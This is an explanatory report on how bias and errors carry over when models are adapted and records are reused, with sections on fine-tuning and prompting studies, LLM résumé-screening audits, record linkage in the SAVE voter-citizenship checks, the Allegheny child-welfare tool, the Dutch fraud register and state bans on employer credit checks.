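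Some debiasing of the earlier model survives fine-tuning. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) first trained a model to detect hate speech while penalising it for relying on group names such as "Muslim". They then fine-tuned it on new posts without the penalty. On harmless newspaper sentences that mentioned those groups, the final model was right 81% of the time, compared with 75% when the first stage had no penalty. Applying the penalty during the final training gave 84%. The results may differ from those of Steed and colleagues because this method taught the model to do a similar task with less bias, while the method that failed for Steed and colleagues edited word representations without reference to any task.

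### When fine-tuning leaves a bias in place

Image models give clearer evidence of transfer. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, planted a bias by adding a small yellow square to some of the dog pictures in a large training set. They adapted the resulting model to other tasks using pictures without squares. When they put squares on test pictures, the adapted models made more mistakes than models whose original training data had no squares.

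Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose a pretrained model scores job applicants by adding 1 point for each year of experience and subtracting 2 points for membership of a women's rugby club. An employer fine-tunes it on 500 past applicants, none of whom mentioned such a club. After each example, training changes each weight by an amount proportional to

- the error in the prediction × the value of that feature

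The rugby feature is 0 for all 500 applicants, so its weight never changes. The first applicant to mention the club still loses 2 points, although nothing in the employer's own data justifies this. Large models are more complicated, but Salman and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a simple model to explain why biases can persist.

Researchers found that bias also transfers through ordinary features. They trained a model to judge whether faces were old or young, using photographs in which most of the old people were men and most of the young people were women. They then retrained only its last layer, which turns the model's internal description of a picture into an answer, on equal numbers of old and young men and women. The model still tended to judge men as old. In another test, they used a standard pretrained model without planting or amplifying any bias, and some of its existing quirks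 also survived retraining.

Salman and colleagues tried to remove the yellow-square bias by spreading the squares evenly across all types of picture in the new data. Some bias remained when they retrained only the last layer, but it disappeared when they retrained every layer. Balancing the new data may therefore not be enough if most of the model stays frozen, and it cannot correct a bias tied to a feature that is missing from those data.

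### Prompting changes the answers but not the model

Many organisations now adapt language models by prompting, which needs no training. Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues at Apple tested whether bias carries over in this case in *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (2024). They used four models from the Llama, Falcon and Mistral families and 3,160 sentences in which a pronoun could refer to a person in either of two occupations. Such a sentence might read "The mechanic greeted the receptionist because she was early". If a model picks the mechanic in 70% of sentences with "he" and 30% of those with "she", its bias for that occupation is 40 points.

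One measure of this bias came from the words the models were most likely to produce next, and another came from their answers to multiple-choice questions. Across 40 occupations, the two measures had a correlation of at least 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation was still at least 0.92 when the models were instructed to be fair or to be biased.

*Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to other traits and another task. Correlations were at least 0.98 for age but lower for religion (0.69), sexual orientation (0.47) and nationality (0.42).

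Sivakumar and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by changing the instructions. With the smaller Llama model, the average gender bias on the sentences was 27.8 points. Asking the model to promote gender equality lowered the bias only to 25.8, and asking it to reconsider its answers raised the bias slightly. A method that first replaces gendered words with neutral ones reduced it to 5.7, and telling the model that most people in each occupation were of the less typical sex reduced it to 9.3. However, no method removed the correlation in all four models, so they argue that developers should correct the pretrained model itself.

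These correlations are easy to misread because they measure how similar the pattern of bias is, regardless of its size. Suppose a model's biases for four occupations are 40, 20, −20 and −40 points, and prompting reduces them to 4, 2, −2 and −4. The correlation is a perfect 1, although the biases are 90% smaller. Similarly, the larger Llama model's average bias fell from 22.0 to 9.9 points when the researchers asked it multiple-choice questions, but the correlation was 0.94.

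### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Model | How the researchers adapted it | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steed and colleagues | RoBERTa, which fills in missing words | Fine-tuning on a large dataset | Changing the pretrained model had little effect |
| Salman and colleagues | Image classifiers | Retraining the last layer or all layers | Biases survived, least often when all layers changed |
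| Sivakumar and colleagues | Larger models that predict the next word | Prompting | Bias before and after had the same pattern |

Differences in method explain much of the conflict. Fine-tuning on hundreds of thousands of biographies gives a model many chances to replace its old associations. Prompting doesn't change the model, so the Apple researchers were comparing a model with itself. They also used the same sentences and measure both times, which makes a high correlation more likely, whereas Steed and colleagues compared two different measures on two different tasks.

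The teams also asked different questions. Steed and colleagues found a correlation too, of 0.43 for the biographies and 0.59 for the comments. They then changed the pretrained model, saw little effect, and concluded that the correlation arose mostly because the web text and the fine-tuning data reflect the same culture. The Apple teams did not make that kind of change, and they say they do not claim to show a cause.

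Model type probably matters less than adaptation method. According to Sivakumar and colleagues, an earlier team led by Cao fine-tuned both types of model and found little transfer of bias in either, though it attributed this to mismatched measures and noisy data. No study in this group varied model type, adaptation and measurement one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown. The evidence suggests that a firm should check the fine-tuning data first if it has plenty of relevant examples, and the original model first if it only writes prompts or retrains a small part of the model.

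Benchmark scores are also weak evidence about actual decisions. The pronoun test has no applicant, job or record of who would have done the work well. Half of its sentences are ambiguous, and in those the model has only a stereotype to rely on. The larger Llama model's bias under prompting was 17.1 points on ambiguous sentences and 2.7 points on sentences that made the answer clear. A résumé contains much more information than either kind of sentence, and an employer may use the model's answer in ways that increase or reduce its effect. Finding out whether a model would reject qualified women requires testing it on job applications.

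### Language models as résumé screeners

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran such a test on 14 language models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They copied the design of Kline, Rose and Walters's correspondence study, using matched pairs of invented candidates for about 6,000 real job postings. They told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no on whether to offer a phone interview.

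The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured white names by 2.1 percentage points, more than the 1.6 points Kline and colleagues found among large employers. It gave the two candidates different answers in 1,396 of 24,024 pairs and favoured the white name in 953 of those. Most of the 13 newer models favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points, and the rest showed no significant gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.9 points, while ten of the twelve newer models tested for sex bias favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

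Gao and colleagues think that developers' later training, which aims to make models behave acceptably, first overcorrected the bias and then brought the models closer to neutral. OpenAI's models fit this account, since the newest one tested had no gap on either trait. But the researchers did not examine how any company trained its models, and they tested only one model from before 2024.

The audit also shows that a benchmark can be a poor predictor of a model's decisions. In the Apple tests, the larger Llama model tended to link men with traditionally male occupations, but a later Llama model of the same size favoured women when Gao and colleagues asked it to screen applicants. A stereotype about who does a job differs from a preference between two candidates for it, and a model may have one without the other.

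A gap of 3 percentage points can be small or large depending on how many people pass. If a model accepts 60% of one group and 57% of another, the four-fifths ratio is 0.95. If it accepts 10% and 7%, the ratio is 0.7, which is below the 0.8 threshold.

A model's judgement of a résumé can also depend on how the employer asks for it. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) gave four language models 210 résumés for 14 jobs and asked for judgements in six forms, including pass or fail, a numerical score and a choice between two candidates. They varied names associated with race and ethnicity, and Indian surnames associated with caste, and found little or no bias. Numerical scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than pass-or-fail judgements did. When the models chose between two candidates, the order of the résumés affected the choice.

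Order effects can look like discrimination. If a model picks the first résumé 60% of the time regardless of content, and a tester always puts the white name first, white candidates will appear to have a 20-point advantage. Showing every pair in both orders removes the problem. Roy and colleagues cite a 2026 audit of hiring, lending and medical triage by Vohra and Ravikiran, in which ties and order preferences were as large as the demographic effects. This is also a reason to be cautious about lending, where there are far fewer tests of language models than in hiring.

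Earlier audits found more bias. Roy and colleagues mention a large 2025 experiment in which several models scored women's names higher and Black men's names lower when qualifications were similar. They describe the evidence on caste as mixed. Results differ by model, prompt and year, so an employer cannot rely on a published audit of a different setup. Having a person make the final decision may not solve the problem, since another 2025 experiment found that biased recommendations from a language model changed reviewers' choices. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) links the use of models with similar faults by many employers to unequal rates of exclusion across those employers.

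Like other tests with matched résumés, these audits cannot detect systemic discrimination. For example, a model could treat all names alike but give great weight to an unbroken employment history, which earlier discrimination may have made less common in one group.

### Assistants that remember

Personal facts can also move between tasks without any training. Some AI assistants keep notes about their users and add them to the instructions for later requests. Suppose a woman mentions her pregnancy to an assistant when she asks for advice on sleep. A month later, she asks it how much salary to request in a new job. If the second request includes the note about her pregnancy, it can affect the answer even though she didn't mention it again. The first conversation is then the source context, and the stored note is a feature in a different decision.

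The basic test is to ask a model the same question with and without a stored user profile. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) reports this test on 15 language models, using questions about emotions. Adding a profile significantly changed the performance of 11 models, usually for the worse. Accuracy also differed between demographic groups, both in understanding emotions and in giving advice.

A user profile held in memory can change a model's answers without biasing them against a group. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly without a profile, and 75 with a profile from either of two groups. The profile has made it less accurate, but equally so for both groups. If it answers 78 correctly for one group and 72 for the other, there is also a 6-point gap between the groups. This comparison works only if the right answer does not depend on who is asking. *The Personalization Trap*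 recommends that developers check for gaps on questions of this kind before they add memory to a product. The check is harder for salary advice, because the answer should depend on a user's experience and location but not on her sex.

The way a test conveys the user's identity also affects the results. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compares several methods, from a plain statement of the user's gender to a name or a past conversation. Explicit statements produced stronger bias than subtler cues, but they are less common in real use. A test that inserts "the user is a woman" may therefore overstate the bias most users encounter, though it may be more accurate for an assistant whose notes record such facts explicitly. Questions about emotions also differ greatly from decisions about pay or credit, so these experiments show that stored facts can change a model's answers,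 but not how often people lose a job or a loan as a result.

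## Linked records and the errors they spread

A government agency or screening company that combines several organisations' databases must first work out which entries concern the same person, a task called record linkage. If it makes a mistake in this, or if one of the databases is wrong, the error can affect every decision that uses the combined file.

Linkage can burden one group more than another in four ways:

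- Software attaches strangers' records to members of the group more often.
- The group's records are more often out of date.
- Members of the group appear in more databases because they use more public services.
- One agency records a suspicion about them, and the next agency treats it as a fact.

### How record linkage works

Suppose a landlord's screening company wants to know whether an applicant has a criminal record. No shared number connects the rental application to the court's file, so the company has to compare personal details.

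1. It chooses identifiers, which are details that appear in both files and help to tell people apart, such as name, date of birth and address.
2. It puts them in the same format, so that "3 May 1980" and "05/03/80" agree.
3. It compares the applicant's details with entries in the court file.
4. It accepts the entries that agree closely enough.

Exact matching accepts an entry only if the chosen identifiers are identical. It fails when a clerk misspells a name, or when one file has "María García López" and the other has "Maria Garcia". Approximate matching tolerates such differences and estimates how likely it is that two entries concern the same person. Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter set out the standard method in 1969, in *A Theory for Record Linkage*. It uses two probabilities for each identifier:

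- m, the chance that the identifier agrees when the entries concern the same person
- u, the chance that it agrees when they concern different people

Agreement multiplies the odds of a true match by m/u. Suppose a person's surname agrees across two files 95% of the time, and typing errors and name changes account for the rest. If 1 in 1,000 people have the surname, agreement multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.001 = 950. If 1 in 100 people have it, agreement multiplies the odds by only 95. This is the same arithmetic used to guess someone's group from their phone plan and supermarket.

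Any method will make some false matches, which join entries about different people, and some missed matches, which leave one person's entries apart. Loosening the matching rule reduces missed matches but produces more false ones. Which error is worse depends on the file. A false match with a criminal record can lead a landlord to turn down an applicant, while a missed match with a naturalisation certificate can make a citizen look like a foreigner.

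### Wrong matches in background checks

In 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in California. The dealer refused to sell him one because his credit report from TransUnion, one of the three large US credit bureaus, carried an alert that his name matched one on a Treasury Department list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. TransUnion had compared only first and last names. According to the Supreme Court's 2021 opinion in *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, 8,185 members of the class action had such an alert in their files, and TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of them to other businesses.

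The risk of a false match depends on how common a name is and on how many identifiers the company compares. Suppose a court file covers 1,000,000 people whose birth dates are spread evenly over 50 years, and an applicant has no criminal record. The table shows how many strangers in the file would match the applicant on average.

| What the company compares | 1 in 10,000 people have the applicant's full name | 1 in 1,000,000 people have it |
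|---|---|---|
| Full name | 100 | 1 |
| Full name and year of birth | 2 | 0.02 |
| Full name and full date of birth | 0.005 | 0.00005 |

If the company compares only name and year of birth, the applicant with the common name will be matched to two strangers' records on average, while the other applicant has about a 2% chance of being matched to one. Adding the day and month of birth makes a false match unlikely for both.

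Some groups share far fewer surnames than others. In *Access Denied*, a 2020 investigation of tenant screening for The Markup and The New York Times, Lauren Kirchner and Matthew Goldstein cited census figures showing that more than 12 million Latinos in the United States share just 26 surnames. Latino applicants are therefore more exposed to loose name matching. The figures don't measure how often companies get these applicants' records wrong. Measuring that would require checking a large sample of reports against the people they describe.

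Health researchers have studied linkage errors more directly, though mostly missed matches. In a 2011 paper, *Differential Record Linkage by Hispanic Ethnicity and Age in Linked Mortality Studies*, Joseph Lariscy found that links between US health surveys and death records were of lower quality for Hispanic people, especially those born abroad. If the software misses someone's death record, that person still counts as alive, so a group with many missed matches can look healthier than it is. The same group can therefore suffer from false matches in one system and missed matches in another.

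### Outdated citizenship records: SAVE

The Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements program (SAVE) is an online service of US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), part of the Department of Homeland Security. SAVE looks people up in existing files and does not use a model trained on examples.

For decades, agencies mainly used SAVE to check whether immigrants qualified for public benefits. Election offices rarely used it because they had to pay for each search, enter voters one at a time and supply an immigration number they seldom had, as Friedman and Orey (2026) explain in *Evaluating How the USCIS SAVE System Performs in Practice*. In 2025 the Trump administration dropped the fee, added Social Security records and let states upload whole voter lists. Records collected for immigration and social insurance now inform decisions about who may vote.

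The Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026) describes most of the steps in a query. Emails obtained by ProPublica and The Texas Tribune describe the third step.

1. A state uploads a voter's name, date of birth and full or partial Social Security number.
2. The Social Security Administration looks for a matching person and returns the citizenship status on file.
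3. If that file doesn't show a citizen, Homeland Security searches other databases.
4. SAVE confirms that the voter is a citizen or asks the state for more information.
5. If SAVE still cannot confirm citizenship, the state must ask the voter for proof.

The Social Security file is often wrong about naturalised citizens. Many immigrants get a Social Security number years before they become citizens, and the agency has historically relied on them to come in and report the change, according to Putterman (2026) of the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Homeland Security's own files are more accurate, but a USCIS official told Missouri that SAVE could search some of the best ones only with an immigration number, which it couldn't always find. So a mistake about a naturalised citizen may require both an outdated record in one database and a missed match in another. Other people at risk, according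 to USCIS, include those born abroad to American parents and never issued an official record of citizenship, and those who became citizens automatically as children through a parent.

Linking records by partial numbers also risks false matches. Former Social Security officials told ProPublica that misspelled names and partial numbers would lead to mix-ups, such as between two women named Jane Smith, only one of whom is a citizen.

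### Why most flagged people can be citizens

Even a small share of outdated records can produce a list made up mostly of citizens, because noncitizens on voter rolls are so rare. Suppose a state has 1,000,000 registered voters, 50,000 of them naturalised citizens, and a tenth of those naturalised citizens have an outdated record. A query that used only those records would flag 5,000 citizens. If it also flagged 100 real noncitizens, about 98% of the 5,100 names on the list would belong to citizens.

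If those 100 were the only noncitizens, the query would classify 99.5% of voters correctly. But it would flag one naturalised citizen in ten and nobody who was born a citizen. The burden would therefore fall on people of foreign origin, even though the query doesn't use national origin. If only one in a thousand naturalised citizens had an outdated record, the query would flag 50 citizens and 100 noncitizens, so a third of the list would be citizens.

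SAVE flags far fewer people than the query in this example because it also searches other databases. NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026) reports that the government told the Court SAVE had checked more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635 as potential noncitizens. That is 0.04%, compared with 0.5% in the example. According to ProPublica, the rate was also 0.04% in an internal document from August 2025, but SAVE found no match or needed more information for another 3.1% of voters. Some of these people may also have to prove their citizenship, so the number flagged may understate how many people the system inconveniences.

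### What happened in Texas and Missouri

In October 2025 the Texas Secretary of State announced that SAVE had identified 2,724 potential noncitizens among more than 18 million voters, or 0.015%. The office sent the names to counties without checking them first. The list included Nel, a man born in South Africa who had become a citizen as a teenager more than a decade earlier. He got a letter giving him 30 days to prove his citizenship or lose his registration, according to Michigan Public's *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters* (2025).

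Texas already held better evidence on some of these voters. People who register to vote while getting a driving licence must show the Department of Public Safety proof of citizenship. According to emails described by The Texas Tribune, the secretary of state's office did not ask the department to check the flagged voters until May 2026. In July the office told counties to reinstate any removed voters who had already shown this proof, as Contreras (2026) reported in *Texas finds some registered voters wrongly flagged as noncitizens*.

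By September, Texas had referred 117 people for investigation over noncitizen voting and confirmed that nearly 600 other flagged voters were citizens, according to *Texas and feds announce noncitizen voting charges against seven people* (Contreras, 2026). If all of these people were on the October list, about 22% of the list were confirmed citizens. The other 2,000 or so may include noncitizens who registered but never voted and citizens who didn't answer a letter. The state had made a similar mistake in 2019, when it announced that 95,000 registered voters might be noncitizens. Many were naturalised citizens with outdated records, and the state settled a lawsuit, according to Votebeat (2025).

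Missouri searched SAVE for only about 6,000 voters whom it already had reason to doubt. It then told counties to block the voters SAVE flagged from voting while officials checked them. The Boone County clerk found her employee's initials on the second flagged voter's form, because the employee had helped him register at his naturalisation ceremony. USCIS sent the state corrected results and later gained access to passport records, which are more up to date for some people born abroad. In January 2026 the state sent counties shorter lists and told them to restore the voters it had flagged by mistake.

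The table also includes a county in Arizona. Declare's *Texas, Arizona Officials Release New Findings about Noncitizen Voters* (2026) reports that prosecutors there investigated the flagged people who had voted.

| Place | People flagged | Confirmed as citizens or dropped from the list | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, whole state | 2,724 | nearly 600 | about 22% |
| Denton County, Texas | 84 | at least 12 | at least 14% |
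| Boone County, Missouri | 74 | 41 | 55% |
| St. Louis County, Missouri | 691 | 558 | 81% |
| Maricopa County, Arizona (flagged people who had voted) | 60 | 52 | 87% |

These shares are hard to compare. In Denton County, 12 people proved they were citizens, and staff had registered another 14 who had stated on their forms that they were not. The status of the other 58 was unresolved, so the true share of citizens could be anywhere from 14% to 83%. The Maricopa figure may be high because it leaves out people who never voted, and noncitizens whom a clerk registered by mistake probably vote less often than citizens do. The reports also sometimes conflict. SAVE flagged 97 voters in Travis County, Texas. The Texas Tribune reported that 11 of them had already proved their citizenship to the Department of Public Safety, but a county filing quoted by The Washington Times (2026) gives the number as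 65.

### The government's account of SAVE's accuracy

USCIS says that when SAVE flags people who claim to be citizens, its staff check the records by hand before sending a result to the state. The Washington Times reports that the agency told Congress its staff got 99% of these checks right in 2024 and 98% in 2025, and that it cut its target from 99% to 97%. The agency said cases had become more complex and it had lost many experienced employees.

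Even if manual checks are right 98% of the time, far fewer than 98% of the people they flag may be noncitizens. Suppose staff check 10,000 people, of whom 200 are noncitizens. If staff identify all 200 but also mark 200 citizens as noncitizens, they are right 98% of the time, yet half of the people they flag are citizens. According to the groups that sued, the government had still not published an overall error rate for SAVE when the case reached the Supreme Court in September 2026.

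Brian Broderick, who runs the USCIS division responsible for SAVE, accepts that the system can't always find the latest information on people born abroad. He argues that SAVE only identifies people whose citizenship it can confirm, and that states must decide what to do about the rest. The states' agreements with Homeland Security require further checks, but Texas sent out its list unchecked, and Missouri told counties to suspend voters before checking.

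### SAVE after the November 2026 election

In June 2026 a federal judge blocked the expanded system for breaking privacy and administrative law. On 25 September the Supreme Court let it resume for now, reasoning that a 1996 immigration law probably overrides the limits on sharing these records. The majority accepted that one challenger, a naturalised voter in Louisiana with an outdated Social Security record, would probably have had to supply extra proof of citizenship. In dissent, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected that the majority had not weighed the harm to citizens whose registrations states might cancel.

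Federal law bars states from systematically removing voters within 90 days of a federal election, so the ruling came too late for mass checks before the November vote. Five weeks before the vote, the search for noncitizens had not led to any purges large enough to matter, according to News From The States' *Trump thwarted in hunt for rare noncitizen voters as midterms near* (2026). Now that the election is over, the 90-day rule no longer blocks bulk searches, but the lawsuit could still end them.

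A study of four jurisdictions, published on 7 December by the Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, found that 22% of the people SAVE flagged were citizens (News From The States, *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters, report finds 1 in 5*, 2026). The centre concluded that SAVE performs poorly as the only check of citizenship but is useful as a first screen (Nissenbaum, *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable*, 2026). Richer, writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that the system's return would change little and might slightly improve voter rolls (*Supreme Court Reauthorizes SAVE Program, but It's Not as Big a Deal*, 2026).

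There is a reasonable case for using SAVE as a screen, because it can clear most of a state's voters quickly and it helped Utah find 27 noncitizens and 25 likely ones among more than 2 million records. But how much it harms naturalised citizens depends on what officials do next. If they check licence and passport records before writing to anyone, many wrongly flagged citizens will never hear about the error. If they send letters straight away, those citizens have to find their papers, and anyone who misses the letter may lose their registration.

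### Families with more records: the Allegheny screening tool

A record can be correct, current and matched to the right person, and still disadvantage a group because other groups have no such records. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, links files on child welfare, jail, juvenile probation, mental health care, addiction treatment and other public services. In August 2016 it began using these files in the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores reports of child neglect from 1 to 20. Unlike SAVE, the tool is a learned model. It estimates the chance that the authorities will remove a child from home within two years. Hotline staff see the score when they decide whether to send an investigator.

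The best-known critic, the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, found in her 2018 book *Automating Inequality* that a quarter of the features in the original model measured use of programmes for people on low incomes. The county has no record of therapy, addiction treatment or nannies that parents pay for privately, so in her view the tool treats poverty as a sign of poor parenting.

Suppose 20 of 100 parents with public health insurance have had treatment for addiction, as have 20 of 100 with private insurance, but the county's files record 18 of the 20 in the first group and 2 of the 20 in the second. If the model raises the score of anyone with a treatment record, it raises 18 scores in the first group and 2 in the second, although the groups are equally likely to have had treatment. Even if treatment does predict danger to a child, the model treats 18 privately insured parents as if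 they had never had any. Where Black families are poorer on average, and so more likely to have public insurance, the model will also raise Black parents' scores more often than other parents' scores.

Label bias is also a risk, because the county helps decide which children leave home. Rhema Vaithianathan, who led the team that built the tool, and her colleagues addressed this with data from outside the child-welfare system. In *Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model for Screening Child Maltreatment Referrals* (2020), they found that children with high scores went to hospital with injuries about three times as often as children with low scores. This is good evidence that the score measures more than the county's own practices. But it doesn't settle Eubanks's objection, because equally endangered children from families with few public records might still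 get low scores. Testing that would require comparing injury rates among children who have the same score but different kinds of insurance.

Defenders of the tool add that hotline staff could already look up most of these records and had to weigh them in a hurry. In a 2019 evaluation for the county, Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince of Stanford found that staff became somewhat better at identifying children who needed help, and that the gap between how often the county opened cases for Black and white children narrowed.

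Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues reached a less favourable result in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). They calculated that if the score alone had decided which reports to investigate, the investigation rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. With staff making the decisions, the gap was 9 points. These findings are compatible because the tool never decided alone, so the 20-point gap is hypothetical, and a score can improve decisions on average even if staff often need to overrule it. But a county that told staff to follow the score more closely could lose much of the benefit.

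### A suspicion that becomes a fact: the Dutch fraud register

From 2013 until February 2020, the Dutch tax authority kept a register of possible fraud called the Fraude Signalering Voorziening, or FSV. It listed about 270,000 people. Staff added people whose tax returns looked suspicious or who were named in tips. They also recorded requests for information from other public bodies, so someone could end up on the list because the police or a municipality had asked about them. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found that staff had instructions to judge the risk of fraud partly by people's nationality and appearance.

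Officials often treated an entry in the register as proof of fraud, although it was not. Some people on the register could not get a payment plan for their tax debts or enter a debt-relief scheme. The consultancy PwC, which investigated for the finance ministry, found that the tax authority had also shared information from the register with other public bodies.

In April 2022 the data protection authority fined the tax authority €3.7 million, its largest fine until then. The regulator found that the register had no legal basis or clearly defined purpose and contained wrong and outdated information, and that the tax authority had kept entries too long and protected them poorly. The tax authority had also waited more than a year to ask its privacy officer for advice. The following month the government acknowledged that institutional racism had occurred at the tax authority. The size of the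 register doesn't show how many suspicions were wrong. Many entries may have been justified, but an office that received only a name had no way to tell which ones.

An office that treats every entry alike can pass on unequal treatment without knowing anyone's nationality, like the employer in the earlier example who turned away everyone with a police record. EU law restricts such reuse of data through purpose limitation and, in some cases, its ban on social scoring.

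Sharing can also make one suspicion look like several. Suppose 1% of taxpayers commit a certain fraud, and a tip about someone multiplies the odds that they committed it by four. The odds rise from 1:99 to 4:99, a probability of about 4%. If the tax office, a municipality and a benefits agency each copy the tip into their files, an analyst who finds three entries may count them as independent evidence and put the odds at 64:99, a probability of about 39%, even though all three entries come from the same tip.

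SAVE results have spread in a similar way. Broderick said that when SAVE flags voters as noncitizens, Homeland Security also receives their names for possible criminal investigation. By March 2026 the department had sent more than 20,000 names to its investigators, The Washington Times reports. In July it said it had found about 2,500 noncitizen voters in Georgia. But most had only applied to register and were still "pending", according to *Most 'noncitizen voters' DHS found in Georgia were never voters at all* (Groves, 2026).

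A letter from the Office of Senator Padilla (2026) summarises a more serious allegation by a whistleblower. The whistleblower says that USCIS managers pressed staff to enter law-enforcement records against supposed unlawful voters after about 12 minutes' work on each, and that some of the records were likely to be false. If this is true, a doubtful match in one database could become a law-enforcement record in another.

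An agency that receives a suspicion can reduce the damage if each entry shows who made it, on what evidence, and whether anyone has confirmed it. Corrections also have to reach everyone who received the original entry. When a Texas county confirms that a flagged voter is a citizen, it corrects the voter roll, but investigators who already have the name also need the correction.

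## Credit reports in hiring, and what happened when they were banned

When a file compiled for one purpose does harm when used for another, the obvious remedy is to ban the second use. Since 2007, a number of US states have banned the use of credit reports in hiring. The bans began at different times and exempted some jobs, so economists could compare workers who were covered with similar workers who were not. The bans appear to have helped people with bad credit find work, but they also appear to have made it harder for Black job-seekers, the opposite of what supporters had expected.

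### What an employer sees

Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, the three largest US credit bureaus, sell reports to employers. The reports contain a person's credit history and public records such as bankruptcies and court judgments, according to *Employer Credit Checks* (Corbae and Glover, 2024). In a 2010 survey, about 60% of employers said they checked the credit of at least some applicants.

Friedberg, Hynes and Pattison (2021) report in *Who Benefits from Bans on Employer Credit Checks?* that credit bureaus and screening companies market credit reports as evidence of character, financial prudence and the risk of fraud. Hiring managers give similar reasons for using them, and some also fear a lawsuit if they hire someone who steals. Few seem to apply a mechanical rule, and most firms let candidates explain a bad entry. Depending on the type of job, 31 to 61% of employers named debts in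 collection as the most important item in a report, while only 3 to 17% named a past bankruptcy.

Several studies have found little correlation between credit reports and job performance. But they could easily have missed rare, costly events such as embezzlement, which many employers say they worry about.

Critics' two main objections, both raised by the think tank Demos, were that credit history is irrelevant to employment and that checks can make racial discrimination worse. Black Americans have worse credit on average, so an employer who rejects people with bad credit will reject a larger share of Black applicants than of others. Where unequal lending or pay caused part of the difference in credit, the result is systemic discrimination, as with the warehouse employer who turned away anyone with a loan default.

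### The trap for people without work

A Massachusetts state senator, Michael Barrett, complained that the overuse of credit reports "takes you down when you are down". People need a job to pay their bills and repair their credit, but bad credit makes it harder to get the job. Corbae and Glover built a mathematical model of this trap. It works as follows:

1. Some workers are patient and others are not. Patient workers repay their debts more often, and they also put in the effort that makes them more productive.
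2. Employers cannot observe productivity before they hire someone. They treat good credit as a sign of it and create more jobs for people who have good credit.
3. People with jobs borrow and repay, which slowly improves their records. A single default does far more damage than one repayment can undo.
4. People without jobs do not borrow in the model, so they have no way to show that they repay.

A productive worker who defaults after a large unexpected bill and then loses her job will look unproductive to employers who check her credit report. Being judged by credit records adds about one day to the typical productive job-seeker's search, compared with a world in which employers could see how productive she was. It adds almost 13 days for the 10% of productive job-seekers with the worst records, and nearly a month for the worst 1%.

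The researchers then banned credit checks in the model. The table shows the share of unemployed workers who find a job each month.

| What employers can see | Productive workers | Less productive workers |
|---|---|---|
| Credit records | 49.1% | 38.8% |
| No credit records (a ban) | 46.8% | 46.8% |
| True productivity | 52.3% | 32.2% |

The ban ends the trap, because a bad record no longer delays anyone's next job. But employers can no longer tell the two kinds of worker apart, so less productive workers find jobs 13 days sooner on average and productive workers take 2 days longer. Only 40% of people in the model end up better off. Young workers who don't yet know which type they will be gain on average, because they start out unemployed with short credit histories.

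Bans also affect credit markets, because people have less reason to repay their debts when good credit no longer helps them get hired. This effect was tiny in the model. In real credit files, Corbae and Glover found that people with scores one standard deviation above average became 1.1 percentage points more likely to fall behind on a debt after a ban.

The model's conclusion about efficiency depends on the assumption that people who repay their debts are better workers. Corbae and Glover infer this partly from a survey in which people who had been late with debt payments earned about 20% less than others of similar age, education and occupation. But low earnings can also cause late payments. The model also doesn't include racial groups or unfair lenders. If people defaulted because lenders gave them worse terms, their bad credit records would be weaker evidence of how well they work.

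### Which states restrict the checks in 2026

In 2007, Washington State passed the first state law restricting employers' use of credit reports. New York's took effect on April 18, 2026 (*New York State Extends Credit Check Restrictions Beyond New York City*, The National Law Review, 2026). *New York Is the Eleventh State to Restrict Employers’ Use of Credit History* (Fuchs) lists nine others: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Hawaii, Illinois, Maryland, Nevada, Oregon and Vermont. Corbae and Glover also count Delaware, which would make twelve. Washington, D.C., Chicago, Philadelphia and a few other places have local laws. Elsewhere, employers may use the reports if they follow the federal rules on credit reporting.

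All these laws have exemptions. New York's include police officers, people who need a security clearance, and employees who can sign for $10,000 or more of other people's money. Fuchs points out that New York, unlike the other states, also forbids credit bureaus to supply the reports for jobs that are not exempt. The bureaus may argue in court that federal law overrides this ban.

Bans on employers alone seem to have reduced credit checks only modestly. In Equifax's data, checks fell by about 7 to 11% in states with a ban. This estimate is rough because it comes from one bureau and includes checks for exempt jobs.

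### Who found work after the bans

Most of the studies use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose the share of job-seekers who find work each month rises from 20% to 24% in states that pass a ban, and from 20% to 21% in other states. The estimated effect of the ban is 3 percentage points, assuming the states that passed it would have gained 1 point anyway.

Friedberg and colleagues studied the people the bans were most directly meant to help. They used a government survey that followed 42,030 households from 2008 to 2013 and recorded employment week by week. They counted job-seekers as financially distressed if their household had recently failed to meet its essential expenses. This is a reasonable stand-in for bad credit. In a separate survey, 57% of people who found it very difficult to cover their expenses had low credit scores, compared with 19% of everyone else.

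After a ban, distressed job-seekers found work at a rate 28% higher than the comparison with other states would predict. Friedberg and colleagues apply this to an average search of 26 weeks and conclude that people found jobs about seven weeks sooner and earned an extra $3,700. They get seven weeks by taking 28% of 26, but dividing 26 by 1.28 gives a search of about 20 weeks, so the reduction may be nearer six weeks.

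The gain appeared only among people whose last job was in a field that the bans covered, which makes a general recovery in those states a less likely explanation. Distressed workers hired after a ban also kept their jobs longer than those hired without one.

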